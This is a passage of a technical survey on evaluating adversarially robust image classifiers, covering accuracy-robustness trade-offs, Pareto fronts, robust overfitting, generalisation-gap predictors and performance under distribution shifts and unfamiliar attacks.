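The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison has 99.5% clean accuracy, and the most robust network has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the robust network has the higher expected accuracy only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. If a mistake on an attacked image counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. Few users know the share of attacked images, $p$, this precisely, and it may rise after deployment because a classifier that is easy to fool attracts more attacks.

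An equal average of clean and adversarial accuracy gives each a weight of one half, which amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of all inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses this average to summarise defended image classifiers. It is reasonable for a quick overview, but it assumes far more attacks than most photo services face.

The right weight between accuracy and security depends on the user, so a benchmark shouldn't fix it for everyone. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses benchmarks that record each model's result on every measure separately and let users request rankings with their own weights. Bunzel avoids choosing a weight by not combining the two accuracies.

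Many users would find it easier to state a limit than a weight. Zhang, Chan and colleagues accepted at most one point of lost detection and chose the highest λ that met this limit. A buyer of a spam filter can understand that limit more easily than λ = 0.5. McCoppin and colleagues' threshold, the lowest accuracy at which a classifier is worth using, is a similar limit.

### Pareto fronts

A developer can also compare classifiers without choosing a weight. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the classifiers that no other dominates. Filters A, B and C are all on the front, since the less accurate filters have higher $S$. A new filter can remove an existing one from the front by dominating it, but it can't change whether A dominates B.

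The front can include good compromises that no weight would select. Suppose filter D has $G = 0.96$ and $S = 7$. No other filter dominates it. D scores higher than A only if a word is worth more than two thirds of a point, and higher than B only if a word is worth less than a third of a point. No weight meets both conditions, so D never has the highest total. But a user who needs at least 96% accuracy would choose D, because it is the hardest to evade of the filters that accurate.

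Weights are still useful for producing candidate networks. In TRADES, for example, each value of β gives a different network. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends plotting all the points a method reaches as its setting varies, then comparing the fronts of different methods. This stops researchers from picking the one setting that makes their method look good.

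### Robust selective classification

Other measures often matter besides accuracy and robustness. In selective classification, a classifier can decline to answer when it is unsure and, for example, pass the input to a person. This helps only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong, and an attack can make it confident in a wrong answer.

Sournac and colleagues compared seven adversarial training methods, including their own, EV-AT, under the same conditions. They measured selective classification with AUGRC. To compute it, an evaluator accepts the classifier's answers from most to least confident and tracks the wrong answers accepted so far as a share of all inputs. AUGRC is the average of this share as the number of accepted answers grows from none to all, so lower is better. The table shows results for four of the methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, averaged over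 three training runs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27 |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70 |

On the two accuracies alone, only IKL-AT and EV-AT are on the Pareto front. EV-AT dominates standard adversarial training and the three methods not shown, and IKL-AT narrowly dominates TRADES-AWP. A weighted average of the two accuracies would favour IKL-AT over EV-AT only if accuracy under attack had at least about 80% of the weight.

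Adding measures generally leaves more classifiers on the Pareto front. Adding AUGRC, for example, puts TRADES-AWP on the front because its score is 0.01 better than IKL-AT's. That margin is far smaller than the variation between training runs. IKL-AT leads TRADES-AWP by 0.15 points on clean accuracy and 0.33 points under AutoAttack, and accuracy varies by about that much from run to run. Sampling noise therefore affects which classifiers are on the front, so a plot of the front should show the uncertainty of each point.

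AUGRC also depends on accuracy. IKL-AT misclassifies 43.8% of the attacked images, and even if its confidence were lower on every misclassified image than on any correctly classified one, its AUGRC would be about 9.6. A plot of accuracy against AUGRC therefore partly counts the same errors twice.

AUGRC can detect problems that accuracy misses. Averaged over four ways of varying the training images, and over clean and attacked test images, IKL-AT had higher accuracy than standard adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85). Sournac and colleagues also calculated the share of attacked images a classifier could label if the user tolerated a 5% error rate among its answers. For TRADES-AWP, IKL-AT and another established method, trained with one of the four variations, the share was 18% to 26%. The classifiers would have to pass the rest to a person, although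 their accuracy on attacked images was about 50% to 55%.

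## Can measurements on the training data predict robustness on new data?

Weighted objectives and area scores need measurements on inputs that the classifier did not train on. Some researchers instead look for a quantity that can be computed from a trained network and its training data, and that predicts how well the network will resist attacks on new data. Robust accuracy on the training data is a poor predictor, because a network can keep getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

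### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured how much this effect, robust overfitting, can reduce robust accuracy. Developers usually train an ordinary network for as long as they can, because its accuracy on new data tends to keep improving even after it labels every training picture correctly. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, robust accuracy on the test pictures peaked at 56.8% just after the 100th pass through the training data, when the training schedule cut the size of the updates. It then fell to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training pictures was still dropping.

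| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Highest robust test accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Larger networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but their robustness still fell between the two. Early stopping, which keeps the version of the network from before the decline, removed most of this drop. Weight penalties and two common ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping.

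When training stops can matter more than which method is used. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its best point and got 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The TRADES paper had reported 56.6% with the same network design and attack, which had seemed a large advance over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

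Rice and colleagues also held back 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training, which avoided choosing a version by its test score. For a smaller network, the version chosen this way had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test images.

A likely cause of robust overfitting is that the network memorises pictures from which it can't learn anything robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tested this by shuffling the labels of training pictures classed as unlearnable. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those pictures with the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable pictures seriously reduced robust test accuracy. Robust training accuracy therefore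 counts both memorised and learned pictures.

Memorising isn't always harmful, however. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a simplified two-layer network can fit attacked training data perfectly and still have a small robust test error, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation budget.

### Bounds from theory

Learning theory offers guarantees that link training data to new data. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, start by dividing the space of all possible labelled inputs into $K$ cells before looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is $(K, \epsilon)$-robust if, whenever an input falls in the same cell as a training example, the loss on the two differs by at most $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the expected loss on new data and the average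 loss on $n$ training examples is then at most

$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss. Inside a cell, new inputs do about as well as the training examples there, which accounts for $\epsilon$. The square root covers the chance that the training data contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others.

If a classifier gives the same label to everything within a distance γ of each training input, then $\epsilon$ is zero when the cells are no wider than γ. Robustness to attacks on the training data therefore limits the ordinary generalisation gap. The theorem holds for any bounded loss, so it also covers the robust generalisation gap if the loss is defined as the worst loss within the attacker's budget.

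The problem is the number of cells, $K$. With 50,000 training pictures, 95% confidence and a loss that counts errors, the square root is below ten percentage points only if $K$ is at most about 356. Above about 36,000 cells it exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Splitting the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture into just a dark half and a bright half gives $2^{3072}$ cells, a number with 925 digits. These cells are also far too wide, since two pictures in the same cell can differ by up to 0.5 in every number, about 16 times the usual perturbation budget.

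Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced $K$ with the number of cells that contain at least one training example, multiplied by a term that grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Most cells are empty in practice, so the new bound can be far tighter. It is still too loose to be useful for the split into dark and bright halves. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so its pictures occupy at least ten cells, and even with exactly ten the new bound is about 240%.

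Other bounds account for attacks directly by calculating how much an attacker adds to the complexity of what the network has to learn. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), the addition for a linear classifier is proportional to the attack budget ε and to the limit on the size of the weights. Whether it also depends on the number of inputs varies with how the attack distance and the weights are measured. For example, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and with 3,072 inputs that sum can be 55 times the weights' Euclidean length.

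A valid bound on the gap doesn't necessarily show which of two networks has the smaller gap. The gap can't exceed 100%, so bounds of 300% and 900% give no information about it. Even when the bounds are below 100%, the network with the higher bound may have the smaller gap. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model can generalise well without coming from a robust algorithm in Xu and Mannor's sense. Many researchers therefore give up the guarantee and check whether a quantity that appears in a bound, such as the size of the weights, rises and falls with the gap in real networks.

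### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the largest such check for adversarial training in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of eight choices: the network design, the training method (ordinary, standard adversarial training, TRADES or the related MART), the number of attack steps in training, the optimiser, the batch size, and whether to use augmented images, extra data or early stopping. The robust generalisation gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none had a robust test accuracy above 65%.

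For each network they computed measures from five families on the training data, some of them on both unaltered and attacked pictures:

- **Weight norms** measure the size of the weights. The path norm, for example, squares every weight, feeds in an input made entirely of ones, and adds up the outputs.
- **Margins** measure how clearly the network prefers the correct label, for example by its probability minus that of the runner-up.
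- **Smoothness** compares the network's output on a picture with its output on an altered copy.
- **Flatness** measures how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly.
- **Gradient norms** measure how steeply the loss changes with the input or with the weights.

They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives one measure from each family. The middle column compares only networks with a similar loss on attacked training pictures.

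| Measure | τ with the gap | τ with the gap, similar training loss | τ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Margin on attacked pictures | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Difference between outputs on original and altered pictures | −0.45 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| Sharpness (the opposite of flatness) | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.17 |

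No measure was reliable in every setting, and a training choice could hide a real pattern. In an earlier study of ordinary training, Jiang and colleagues had computed τ among networks that differed in only one training choice, then averaged the results. Kim and colleagues found the individual values too scattered for such an average to mean much. When only the number of attack steps varied, for example, τ for the path norm averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.92. Part of that scatter comes from the method, because a choice with two options produces a single pair of networks, and τ for one pair can only be 1 or −1.

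Kim and colleagues instead held one choice fixed, varied all the others, and averaged τ over the options for the fixed choice. This can expose Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. For example, one weight norm, based on the product of the sizes of all the layers, was roughly 50 to 100 for a small network design and 140 to 200 for a larger one, so pooling the two mostly compares designs. The norm's τ with the gap was 0.18 across all networks and 0.37 within a design.

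The same analysis explains a disagreement with earlier work, which had proposed boundary thickness as a sign of a small gap. Boundary thickness is the width of the zone between two labels where the network isn't confident. It had a τ of −0.02 across the whole collection but worked well among networks from standard adversarial training, the only kind the earlier work had compared.

### Why a small gap is not the goal

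The margin on attacked training pictures best predicts the gap. Larger margins go with larger gaps, and a τ of 0.79 means that the margin orders about nine in ten pairs of models correctly. Kim and colleagues conclude that widening margins beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. They found high robust test accuracy where the average loss on attacked training pictures was between 0.5 and 1.0, rather than where it was lowest.

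But a large margin on attacked training pictures nearly guarantees high robust training accuracy, which widens the gap unless robust test accuracy rises as much. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, the margin's τ with the gap fell to 0.13. The same margin has a τ of 0.60 with robust test accuracy, so networks with wider margins tended to have both larger gaps and higher robust accuracy on new pictures.

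A wider gap can come from a better fit to the training data, as with the training methods SGLR and AWP. The example below is more extreme because the network with the wider gap is also much more robust on new pictures.

| Network | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
| Q | 42% | 40% | 2 points |

P is the better network to deploy, because an attacker fools it on 45% of new pictures instead of 60%. A small gap is a good sign within a single training run, where Rice and colleagues found that test accuracy falls as the gap grows. It can mislead when comparing networks that fit their training data to different degrees. Papers still often treat a small gap as good in itself. For example, Luo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a smaller gap "indicates better robust generalization".

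In ordinary training, it often doesn't matter whether a measurement predicts the generalisation gap or test accuracy. A 2020 contest on predicting generalisation used 550 networks trained to nearly zero loss. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) explain in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that ranking these networks by gap or by test accuracy therefore gives almost the same order. Researchers can't assume this for adversarial training, where robust training accuracy ranged from about zero to 100% in Kim and colleagues' collection of models.

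The gap is also easier to predict than robust test accuracy. Kim and colleagues fitted linear formulas to the networks that resisted attacks on their training data reasonably well. Each formula combined the loss on attacked training pictures with one other measure. The formulas explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap but at most 48% of the variation in robust test accuracy, which is what a user needs to know.

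### Flatness and input gradients

A network sits in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely affect its loss, and many researchers expect such a network to generalise better. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reported a clear relationship between flatness and the robust generalisation gap. Its training method, AWP, alters both the weights and the pictures in the most harmful direction, so that the network learns to withstand both kinds of change.

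Kim and colleagues found little support for flatness as a predictor. For most flatness measures, τ was near zero or had the opposite sign to the one expected. Among networks trained without early stopping and with low loss on attacked pictures, the flatter ones had larger gaps. One flatness measure reached a τ of 0.59 on attacked pictures, mainly because it separates networks with some robustness from those with none. Its τ fell to 0.26 among networks that had learned some robustness. AWP may still be a good way to train, since a method can make networks more robust even if the quantity it targets doesn't rank finished networks well.

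The input-gradient norm was the most reliable predictor of the gap. Among networks with similar training loss, it had the strongest τ of any measure, −0.35, and it also predicted the gap for more than 100 networks from RobustBench, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Networks whose loss changes more steeply with the input tended to have smaller gaps. But the norm's τ with robust test accuracy was −0.17, so choosing a network for its steep gradients would tend to narrow the gap and slightly reduce robustness.

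Kim and colleagues measured all these gaps with a ten-step PGD attack because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. As a check, they computed the gap both ways for 30 networks from RobustBench, and the two figures lay close to a straight line for 28 of them. But those 30 networks are well tested, and PGD can badly overestimate the robustness of networks trained with TRADES, one of the methods in the main study, so some of the 1,344 gaps may be wrong. The main study also covers just one data set, one kind of distance and one family of network designs.

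### The Weight-Curvature Index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine a weight norm with a flatness measure:

$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2 \cdot \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$$

For each layer $k$, $\|W_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$, the trace of the Hessian matrix, is the sum of the loss's curvature with respect to each weight. A higher index is supposed to mean a larger robust generalisation gap.

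The formula comes from a type of bound based on adding random noise to the weights. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ raises the loss by at most about $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$. The bound also contains a penalty that shrinks as the noise grows, $\|W_k\|_F^2/(2\lambda\sigma^2)$, where λ is a constant. Choosing the variance that minimises the sum gives the square root in the index, times $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. If one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve to compensate, $\|W_k\|_F^2$ quadruples in the first layer and the curvature there falls to a quarter, so that layer's term doesn't change.

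Xu and Zhang left out another term of the bound, arguing that it shrinks along with the ones they kept. That term depends on the loss on new data, so the index alone doesn't bound the gap.

Xu and Zhang's main test followed one network design through 200 passes over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and the index rose and fell with the gap. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of many finished networks, because any quantity that grows late in training will follow a gap that also grows late in training. They also adjusted the size of the updates whenever the index passed a threshold. On CIFAR-10, this raised final robust accuracy from 46.35% to 52.98%, but the standard schedule had reached 53.04% at its best point, so early stopping would have gained as much. They acknowledge that the Hessian traces take a lot of computation and that the index fluctuates widely for reasons they don't understand.

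*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) identifies a problem with a related measure, the relative flatness of a network's last layer. That layer computes each label's score from its own row of weights. Adding the same numbers to every row changes all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the measure can grow without limit. The Weight-Curvature Index has the same weakness, because this shift can increase the sum of squared weights in the last layer without changing the curvature. Networks trained by the same recipe probably differ little in this respect, but the index's definition doesn't rule out larger differences.

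Opazo also examined a robustness certificate derived from the flatness measure and found a case where it underestimated the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210. The certificate assumes that the loss has no slope at the end of training. That is true of the average loss over the training data, but single examples can have large slopes that cancel out in the average.

### Fragile measures

Small changes in training can also change a measure without changing the classifier much. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on FashionMNIST with growing amounts of data and recorded the path norm. With one optimiser, the norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the data grew. With another, Adam, it fluctuated around 0.1. When Adam's learning rate was cut to a tenth, the norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000.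 The test error hardly differed between the three set-ups.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had labelled every training picture correctly. It gradually fell with the first optimiser and rose about a hundredfold with Adam. Another measure, from the same theory as the Weight-Curvature Index, was less sensitive to training settings, but its values were almost the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify.

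Zhang and Louis score a measure's fragility by how much it varies among networks with nearly the same test error, after subtracting the variation due to random seeds. The number of parameters scores about zero, while path norms are fragile. But a stable measure can still predict poorly. The number of parameters can't change during training, and in Kim and colleagues' study it had a τ of −0.03 with the robust gap.

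The measure that Zhang and Louis prefer estimates how likely random weights are to fit the training labels. It orders the data sets correctly but ignores how the network was trained. It would give the same value to an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one of the same design, so it is useless for comparing defences. Zhang and Louis tested only ordinary training. In Kim and colleagues' study, the path norm was among the measures that did fairly well, with a τ of 0.63 among networks that had learned some robustness, though those networks were trained with only two optimisers.

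### Two kinds of distance

A joint measure would also need to predict clean accuracy, which seems to involve a different distance from the one that matters for attacks. Mouton and colleagues measured how far training pictures lie from the decision boundary in ordinary networks. The shortest distance, which an attacker looks for, didn't generally predict accuracy on new data. The distance did predict it when they allowed movement only along the three to eight directions in which the training pictures vary most.

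The nearest boundary usually lies in a direction along which real pictures barely vary. For example, changing the black border of a handwritten digit may fool a network, but no new digit will have a grey border. This fits Prach and Lampert's finding that networks rely on small components of a picture that an attacker can easily overwrite. A single margin is therefore unlikely to predict both ordinary generalisation and robustness. A developer could compute both the distance to the nearest boundary and Mouton and colleagues' distance on the same training pictures, but Mouton and colleagues tested theirs only as a predictor of ordinary generalisation.

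### Holding back some data

Predicting robustness from the training data can take more computation than measuring it on new data. In Kim and colleagues' study, the best predictor of the gap requires attacking all 50,000 training pictures. Attacking 1,000 held-back pictures takes a fiftieth of that computation and measures robust accuracy on new data directly, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate will be slightly too high if the developer also uses those pictures to decide when to stop training, but a second held-back set avoids that.

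Developers with only a few hundred labelled examples find it hard to hold any back for testing, so they have the most to gain from a measure computed on the training data. Kim and colleagues' evidence, however, comes from networks trained on 50,000 or more images.

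## Do accuracy and robustness hold up on shifted data and unfamiliar attacks?

Testing on held-out images shows how well a classifier will handle new images from the same source as its training data under the attack the evaluator ran. After deployment, images may come from other cameras and attackers may use other methods. Attacking a classifier on shifted data tests generalisation and robustness together, because a correct answer requires both.

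*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran this kind of test on 706 defended networks, with about 60,700 separate attack evaluations, under two kinds of shift. The 23 dataset shifts change the pictures but keep the attack the network was trained to resist. They consist of four alternative picture collections for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet, and 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Threat shifts use the original pictures with an unfamiliar attack. For networks trained against ℓ∞ alterations of up to 8/255, the six unfamiliar attacks were an ℓ∞ attack with a larger budget (12/255), an ℓ2 attack, two attacks limited by a measure of visual similarity, one that changes colours and one that moves pixels slightly.

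A network trained on CIFAR-10 faces four natural shifts and the 15 corruptions. If $\rho_{ij}$ is its robust accuracy under corruption $i$ at severity $j$, and $\rho_k$ its robust accuracy on alternative collection $k$, the score for shifted data is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{data}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\rho_{ij} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\rho_k\Big)$$

The score for unfamiliar attacks is the plain mean over the six attacks, and the overall score is the mean of that score and the score for shifted data. Each unfamiliar attack therefore has a weight of 1/12 in the overall score, each alternative collection 1/16 and each corruption 1/60. The overall score excludes clean accuracy and robust accuracy on the original test set.

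The average losses of robust accuracy, in percentage points, were large.

| Training data and attack | Shifted data | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 |

Robust accuracy usually falls more than clean accuracy when the data shifts. For the CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy on the original pictures, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% on shifted data, while robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%.

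RobustBench ranks networks separately on corrupted images and on attacked images, and a network can do well in one ranking but very badly in the other. The top network in its corruption ranking had 83.5% clean accuracy on shifted data, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% on the original images and 0.5% on the shifted ones.

### Changes in rank

The ranking on the original test set mostly holds under the shifts, with some striking exceptions. The percentages in the table are robust accuracies for four CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

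| Method | Original data, familiar attack | Shifted data | Unfamiliar attacks | Overall score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 1 | 2 |
| AS | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 2 | 1 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 32.6% | 22 | 57 |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 39.3% | 70 | 3 |

The HAT network fell to 57th because its robust accuracy dropped by 38 to 46 points under the three types of noise, while the average network lost 8 to 12. Each corruption has a weight of only 1/60, so average losses under noise would have raised its overall score by about 1.6 points. That would have lifted it to about 30th, because the networks in the middle of the ranking are so close together. Li and colleagues found this large drop in only one of four published networks trained with HAT, so the fall is poor evidence against the method.

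HE rose in the ranking entirely because of its results on unfamiliar attacks. On shifted data it did worse than HAT, even though HAT had trouble with noise. HAT is therefore the better choice for someone who expects shifted data and familiar attacks, although the overall score places it 57th and HE 3rd.

HE's 46.2% may also be too high. Li and colleagues checked their main attack against AutoAttack and found an average difference of 0.16 points, but they took the settings for the unfamiliar attacks from earlier work. Those settings may be too weak for HE, which is unusual in using only the direction of the network's internal features. The figure should be tested with attacks built for HE before anyone relies on it.

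### The linear trend

For each shift, Li and colleagues plotted the networks' robust accuracy on the original data against their robust accuracy on the shifted data and fitted a straight line. For most dataset shifts the line explained more than 90% of the variation. The line for natural shifts on CIFAR-10 has a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of −6.3, so a network with 70% robust accuracy on the original pictures should have about

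$$0.64 \times 70 - 6.3 = 38.5\%$$

on the shifted ones. Ten more points on the original test set are worth 6.4 points on shifted data.

Robust accuracy on the original data is a better starting point than clean accuracy for estimating robust accuracy on shifted data. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on the original images had no evident relationship with robust accuracy on shifted images, because networks trade off clean and robust accuracy in different ways.

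It may be possible to estimate the line without labelling the shifted pictures. Li and colleagues measured how often two robust networks give the same answer to attacked pictures, and found that agreement on shifted data also followed a straight line against agreement on the original data. That line explained 99% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected CIFAR-10-style pictures, and 95% under one type of noise. Earlier researchers had used the same pattern to predict clean accuracy.

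Extending the line to 100% robust accuracy on the original data gives an estimate of the best that current training methods could achieve. For natural shifts on CIFAR-10, the estimate is 57.7%. Across all dataset shifts, Li and colleagues put the limit at 66% for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 71% for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and 43% for ImageNet. For unfamiliar attacks, the limits are 52%, 35% and 52%, in the same order. But the best ℓ∞ network on CIFAR-10 has only about 71% robust accuracy on the original data, so the estimates for that setting extend the line about 29 points past the last measurement. These limits are therefore only a reason to doubt that more of the same training will be enough.

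The trend is weak for some shifts, including noise, fog, contrast, and drawings and other artistic pictures. It became weaker still when Li and colleagues left out the worse networks, so it fits mediocre networks better than the good ones a user would choose between. They trained 519 of the 706 networks themselves with a handful of recipes, while the published networks came from much more varied methods. The evidence for the trend is therefore weaker than one would expect from a study of 706 networks.

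Robust accuracy against the familiar attack predicted robust accuracy fairly well at larger ℓp budgets and under other ℓp distances, but not against most attacks that aren't limited by an ℓp distance. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it had almost no relationship with robust accuracy against the pixel-moving attack or one of the visual similarity attacks. The colour-changing attack was an exception and followed the trend.

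To find methods that beat the trend, Li and colleagues subtract the line's prediction from the measured result, which gives the effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \rho_{\mathrm{shifted}} - \beta(\rho_{\mathrm{original}})$$

where β is the fitted line. For eight networks that they compared by training method, this was within 1.5 points of zero on shifted data. Under unfamiliar attacks it ran from −2.8 for plain adversarial training to +16.2 for HE. An evaluator who already knows a network's robust accuracy on the original data therefore learns more from testing unfamiliar attacks than from testing most kinds of shifted data.

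Effective robustness, like the generalisation gap, is a bad way to choose a network because it can be higher for a less accurate one. In one comparison, a network with 36 million parameters had 60.9% robust accuracy against the familiar attack and 33.6% against unfamiliar ones. A network of the same family with 267 million parameters had 64.3% and 34.1%. The larger network is better on both, but its effective robustness is lower, at −0.8 compared with +0.4 for the smaller one.

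### Robustness in unseen domains

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that robustness does carry over. They trained networks on several domains at once and tested them on one left out of training. With the PACS collection, for instance, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then label sketches. They used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and the table shows robust accuracy.

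| Pictures | Adversarial training, familiar domains | Adversarial training, unseen domain | Ordinary training, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four styles of picture) | 76.0% | 56.7% | 0.3% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 52.3% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 58.8% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 52.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue from five hospitals) | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.1% |

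The losses on PACS and the hospital images are 19 and 22 points, about the same as the average loss in OODRobustBench. The two teams disagree mostly about what to compare a defended network with. Alhamoud and colleagues compare it with an undefended network, which has almost no robust accuracy anywhere, and Li and colleagues compare it with its own results on familiar data. Both are right, because a defence is still worth having in a new hospital, but its published robust accuracy will be much too high there.

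On the wildlife camera images, the network's clean accuracy fell from 71.6% to 27.5% at new locations. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, so most of the loss did not come from the attack.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also held in the unseen domain. On the first four collections, TRADES gave higher robust accuracy there than plain adversarial training, but lower clean accuracy on all but VLCS.

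Alhamoud and colleagues also certified networks with randomised smoothing. The proof for a single picture assumes nothing about where the picture came from, so it still holds under a shift, but fewer pictures may get a correct label and a useful radius. On PACS, the average certified radius against pixel changes was only about 6% smaller in the unseen domain. That is encouraging, but easy inputs dominate the average, so it is a poor summary. In the unseen hospital, certified accuracy dropped about four times as much as on PACS.

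They had hoped to predict the loss from a standard measure of how different the new pictures are from the training pictures, but this didn't work. Photographs were the furthest from the other PACS domains by this measure, yet the certificates carried over to them best.

### Average and worst-case scores

With several unfamiliar attacks, the evaluator has to decide how to combine the results. In 2019, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed a score for this called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, which compares a network with specialists. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$, it is

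$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}(f, A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}^{*}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of a network adversarially trained against that very attack at that strength. A score of 100 means that a network that never saw the attack does as well as those that trained on it. The division also makes attacks of different difficulty comparable.

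The competitiveness ratio in MultiRobustBench, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, uses a similar reference but divides at each strength before averaging. For example, specialists might score 80%, 60% and 40% at three attack strengths where a network scores 60%, 30% and 0%. The network's Unforeseen Attack Robustness is 90/180, or 50, and its competitiveness ratio is the mean of 75, 50 and 0, which is 41.7. Unforeseen Attack Robustness gives a point of accuracy the same weight at every strength, while the competitiveness ratio gives it more weight at the strongest attacks. Neither score includes accuracy on unaltered pictures unless the evaluator adds a strength of zero.

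Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Defences had made progress when judged by the average over these 180 attacks, but every network did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

The choice between average and worst case can reverse a ranking. OODRobustBench includes two CIFAR-10 networks trained on four kinds of attack, one to minimise the average loss over the four and the other to minimise the highest loss.

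| Training objective | Two ℓp attacks | Four other attacks | Average of all six | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 41.7% | 25.0% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| Highest loss | 29.8% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 29.8% |

The first network is half a point ahead when judged by the average, but the second is nearly five points ahead when judged by the lower group. Both networks had also trained on two of the six attacks, the colour-changing and pixel-moving ones, so those two were already familiar. Li and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to compare different types of defence fairly.

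Even the lowest accuracy under any single attack can overstate robustness if the attacker can try several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a network on 30% of pictures and another fools it on a different 30%. The average and lowest accuracies are both 70%, but only 40% of pictures survive both attacks. AutoAttack already counts a picture as correct only if it survives all four of its attacks, which is the right measure for a security decision.

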